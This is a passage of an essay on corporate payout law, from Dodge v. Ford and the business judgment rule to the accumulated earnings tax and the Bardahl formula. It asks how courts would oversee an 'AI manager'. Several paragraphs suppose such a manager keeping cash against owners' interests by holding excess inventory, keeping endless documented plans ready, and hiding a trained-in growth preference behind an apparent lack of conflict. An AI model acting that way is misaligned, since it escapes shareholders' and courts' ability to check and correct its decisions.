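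In September 1916 the Dodges asked the board to pay out at least half of the cash. Two weeks later, after hearing rumors of the expansion, they wrote that it would be pointless for the directors to consider a dividend if they had already committed the money elsewhere. They sued in November. According to *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, they wanted the court to stop the expansion, order a payment of at least 75% of the cash, and make the company pay out all future earnings it did not reasonably need for emergencies.

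The trial court gave the Dodges much of what they wanted. It ordered a dividend of $19,275,386, which was half the cash minus the special dividends Ford had paid since the Dodges sued. It also banned the smelter and any further growth in the company's fixed assets. Finally, it ordered Ford to pay out, from then on, any liquid assets it did not reasonably need. This last order was a conditional payout rule, under which the court would judge what Ford reasonably needed.

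The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend and reversed almost everything else. "The judges are not business experts," Ostrander wrote, and the company's record suggested that its managers were capable. The evidence on the smelter shows why the judges were cautious. The iron parts of each car cost just under $18, and Henry Ford claimed that the smelter would halve this. At 800,000 cars a year, that would save $7m to $8m a year and repay the construction cost in about a year and a half. But nobody had used the process commercially, so the court would have had to rely on forecasts by Ford and his engineers.

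The court could order the dividend without deciding whether to believe them. Ford had nearly $54m in cash and bonds. If it had immediately set aside the full $24.2m for the plan, it would still have had nearly $30m. It did not need to spend all the money at once, and it was selling cars for cash every day. Even if every part of the plan was worth carrying out, Ford had enough money for both the plan and a large dividend.

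While the case was going on, the courts had also avoided judging the smelter by letting the company spend up to $10m on it, provided that Henry Ford and two other directors promised to repay the money personally if the final decision went against them. Risking their own money gives managers a reason to be careful, but an AI manager would presumably have no money of its own to risk.

Henry Ford's motives also counted against him. Ostrander held that a company exists primarily for the profit of its shareholders, and that directors may choose how to pursue that goal but may not replace it. Ford had said publicly that his ambition was to employ more people and spread the benefits of his industrial system. Under cross-examination, he confirmed saying that the company should not make "such awful profits on our cars" (Kawaguchi 2014).

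Henry Ford may have had better business reasons for retaining profits than he admitted in court. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that Ford was protecting a very valuable monopoly in cheap cars. To keep it, he had to expand and persuade workers to put up with the assembly line while a radical union was trying to organize them. Saying so in court would have damaged his reputation with workers and customers. Other writers think he wanted to deprive the Dodges' new company of cash. Roe doubts that this was the main reason, partly because the brothers had offered to sell Ford their shares for not much more than he eventually paid.

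If Roe is right, Ford's own testimony misled the court about why he was investing. By inference, an AI manager would probably not make Ford's mistake of telling a court that profits were too high, whatever it was trying to achieve.

The court's calculation also depended on Ford having more cash than its plans required. If the directors had approved another $30m of factories before the Dodges complained, the court could not have ordered a large dividend without deciding that some of them were unnecessary. If an AI manager always had another detailed plan ready, a court would have to either judge the plans itself or let the manager keep the money, a choice that Justice Ostrander avoided.

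### What courts examine instead of the decision

Courts usually begin with the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors informed themselves before deciding, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders can overcome it by showing, for example, that the directors had a personal interest in the outcome or did not find out what they needed to know. If the shareholders fail, the court will rarely ask whether the decision was a good one.

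In 1972 American Express bought shares in the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette for $29.9m. By 1975 the shares were worth about $4m, and the board decided to distribute them to American Express's shareholders as a special dividend. Two shareholders sued, arguing that if the company sold the shares instead, it could deduct the loss of about $25m from its taxable gains and save about $8m in tax.

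Unlike the dispute over Ford's smelter, this one did not depend on a forecast of costs or sales. The directors held a special meeting to consider the objection and unanimously rejected it because they thought reporting a $25m loss would lower the price of American Express shares, though an economist might answer that investors could already see what the bank's shares were worth. Greenfield (1976), in *Kamin v. American Express Company*, dismissed the case without a trial because the minutes showed that the directors had known about the tax saving and weighed it. Four of the 20 directors belonged to a pay plan that might have paid them more if reported profits were higher, but Greenfield thought this too speculative to count as self-dealing.

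In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, although they had accepted a price well above the market's. According to Horsey's opinion, the company's managers forecast in July 1980 that it would have about $195m of spare cash over five years, and they suggested share repurchases, higher dividends or acquisitions. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, instead arranged to sell the whole company for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. He had tested the price by asking whether a buyer could use Trans Union's own cash flow to pay off most of the purchase debt within five years. He did not tell the board that he had proposed the price himself.

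The board approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, at which Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no valuation of the company and no documents about the deal, and neither they nor Van Gorkom had read the agreement. The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. It could do so without finding that $55 was too low, because the directors had no sound basis for judging the price.

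American Express's directors won in court after turning down an apparent $8m, while Trans Union's lost after accepting 45% more than the market price. Examining the process can be sensible, since directors who read the documents and ask questions will probably make fewer bad decisions. But a court that examines only the process will not catch a careful board's bad investments.

In 1986 Delaware began allowing companies to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do. Directors can still be liable for disloyalty or bad faith.

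### Relying on someone who knows more

Because no director can check everything, Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, and on outside advisers. The directors must reasonably believe that an outside adviser is an expert on the matter, and the company must have chosen the adviser with reasonable care. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* the court said that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and thought that a few reasonable questions would have revealed how little Van Gorkom knew about the agreement.

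In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about an executive's severance pay at Disney, the same court listed ways for shareholders to overcome this defense. For example, they could show that the directors did not rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent regardless of the expert's advice.

It isn't clear how these rules would apply to an AI manager. The law refers to officers, employees and any other "person", and an AI system is not legally a person. Directors might argue that its reports were company records, or that they had relied on a human officer who presented them. They would also have to show some reason to trust the system, such as a record of accurate forecasts. Delaware requires every director to be human, so an AI manager of a Delaware company would have to answer to a human board, even if the board approved everything it proposed.

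### The tax on accumulated earnings

The accumulated earnings tax is meant to deter tax avoidance, which was not the purpose of Jensen's demand for payout. Shareholders owe income tax on dividends, and they can postpone that tax if the company keeps the money. US Code's *Corporations Improperly Accumulating Surplus* imposes the penalty tax on companies that accumulate earnings to avoid tax on their shareholders. Public companies are not exempt, but most cases concern companies with a few owners who also run the business. In those cases the owners and managers usually agree about keeping the money, and the IRS is the outsider that doubts the business needs it.

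The accumulated earnings tax rate is 20%, according to the Internal Revenue Code's *Imposition of Accumulated Earnings Tax*, updated in April 2026. It was 39.6% when the Florida Bar Journal published *Defending the Accumulated Earnings Tax Case*. The tax comes on top of ordinary corporate tax and applies to what the company improperly kept from that year's income. Most companies can accumulate a total of $250,000 without justifying it. If a company has kept more than it reasonably needs, the law presumes that it meant to avoid tax unless the company proves otherwise.

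A Treasury regulation, *Reasonable needs of the business*, limits retained profits to the amount a "prudent businessman" would consider appropriate for the company's present and reasonably anticipated needs. A company saving for a future project must have "specific, definite, and feasible plans" for the money and must use it within a reasonable time.

Under the regulation, if a plan was reasonable at the end of the tax year, the IRS cannot use later events to argue that it was unreasonable. But it can use them to judge whether the company really meant to carry out the plan. If the company never carries it out, the IRS takes the money saved for it into account when judging whether later savings are reasonable.

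This makes it harder for a company to keep justifying its savings with new plans that it never carries out. It does little to stop an empire builder, who wants to carry the plans out. A company that saves $100m for the plant that will earn only $9m a year, and then builds it, has good evidence that its plan was genuine. The regulation requires the plan to be feasible, but not to have a positive NPV. The tax can even encourage overinvestment, since a company can avoid it by spending the cash on a poor project.

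### The Bardahl formula

A company also needs cash to pay its bills while it waits for its goods to sell and its customers to pay. In a 1965 case about Bardahl, a maker of oil additives, the US Tax Court estimated this need from the length of one operating cycle. The usual version of the formula is

working capital needed = yearly operating costs × (days to sell stock + days to collect payment − days to pay suppliers) / 365

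Ford's 1916 accounts illustrate the calculation, although the modern tax and formula came much later. The company's yearly costs were about $147m. It held about 79 days' worth of stock, waited about 15 days for customers to pay and took about 19 days to pay its suppliers. One cycle therefore lasted about 75 days, and Ford needed about $30m to cover its costs over that time.

Ford's cash, bonds, inventory and unpaid customer bills, minus its short-term debts, came to about $80m, which is $50m more than the formula allows. Subtracting $24.2m for the expansion leaves about $26m for which Ford had no stated use. The trial court had started from almost the same amount, $26.3m, before deducting the dividends already paid. The match is a coincidence, because the court took half of Ford's cash, as the Dodges had asked in their letter.

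Courts differ over details, such as whether to use the average cycle or the longest one in the year. The formula also includes no check on how the manager runs the business. If Ford had held twice as much inventory, its estimated need would have risen by about $32m. An AI manager that wanted to keep cash could therefore justify keeping more by holding more inventory than the business required, and an outsider might find it hard to say how much was too much.

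### Who has to prove what

In the Tax Court, a company can make the IRS prove that its savings were unreasonable. The IRS normally warns the company before claiming that it has kept too much, and the company can respond with a statement of its reasons and the facts behind them. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Burden of proof*, the IRS must then disprove those reasons. It also has the burden of proof if it sent no warning. Under the U.S. Tax Court's *Rule 142*, if asked in time, the court ordinarily decides before trial whether the company's statement is good enough.

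A company that shifts the burden of proof to the tax authority can still lose. In *Youngs Rubber Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1964), a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the company had submitted a statement sufficient to shift the burden, but the Tax Court had still upheld the tax.

Companies have often lost because they had only talked about their plans. Snow Manufacturing, which reconditioned small car parts, said it was saving to expand, but the Tax Court ruled in 1986 that vague discussions and preliminary investigations were not enough, according to LexPlug's *Snow Mfg. Co. v. Commissioner*. The company in *Dixie Inc v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* expected to lose an important tenant in five years, and its managers had a hotel engineer estimate the cost of remodeling. But they adopted no plan and didn't forecast future earnings.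 The owner also testified that when he bought hotels, he usually tried to arrange the purchase through whichever of his companies had the cash.

A company that itemizes its needs can do much better. In *AF Gallun & Sons Corp. v. United States* (1981), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, the company listed ten additional needs totaling $15,745,173. The government accepted only one, worth $295,000. The judge found all ten reasonable, although he said that one might disagree with the exact sum. He also noted that a company does not need a concrete plan for a need that is inherently reasonable or foreseeable.

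### An AI manager with perfect records

An AI manager could probably have supplied everything that was missing in these cases. It could have given Trans Union's directors a valuation and a summary of the agreement before the meeting, and turned Snow's discussions into a dated plan with costs and deadlines. No court has yet judged such a manager, so what follows is inference.

Good records help an outsider judge a plan if companies with sound plans are more likely to keep such records. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and companies document 90% of the sound ones but only 30% of the others. A documented plan then has a 75% chance of being sound. If an AI manager documents every plan equally well, the chance falls to 50%.

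Detailed records would still have some value, because a plan with dates and costs is easier to compare with what happens later. Henry Ford left no record of his reasoning comparable to the system's logs. If the manager could not alter those logs, shareholders who sued might also learn from them what the manager had left out of its report.

Tests of loyalty may be weaker than tests of process. Courts look for directors who gain personally from a decision, such as executives whose bonuses depend on profits. An AI manager with no shares, salary or career would appear to have no conflict of interest, even if its training had given it a strong preference for growth. The human directors above it could be loyal and still approve its projects.

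Legal scholars disagree about how much AI would change the relationship between managers and owners. In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expect AI to reduce agency costs in many routine activities. They think AI systems may first replace human directors in subsidiaries with very limited functions. The law would then deal less with conflicts inside the company and more with harm to outsiders and the goals that people set for the system. In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche argue that technology will not remove conflicts of interest, because somebody inside the company still chooses and controls it.

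If Armour and Eidenmüller are right about goals, courts might return to Ostrander's distinction between the end a company pursues and the means its directors choose. Owners could write that end into an AI manager's instructions, which a judge could read without being a business expert. To find out whether the system followed those instructions when it chose to build a plant, the court would need other evidence, such as tests of how the same system invests when given each project's exact value.
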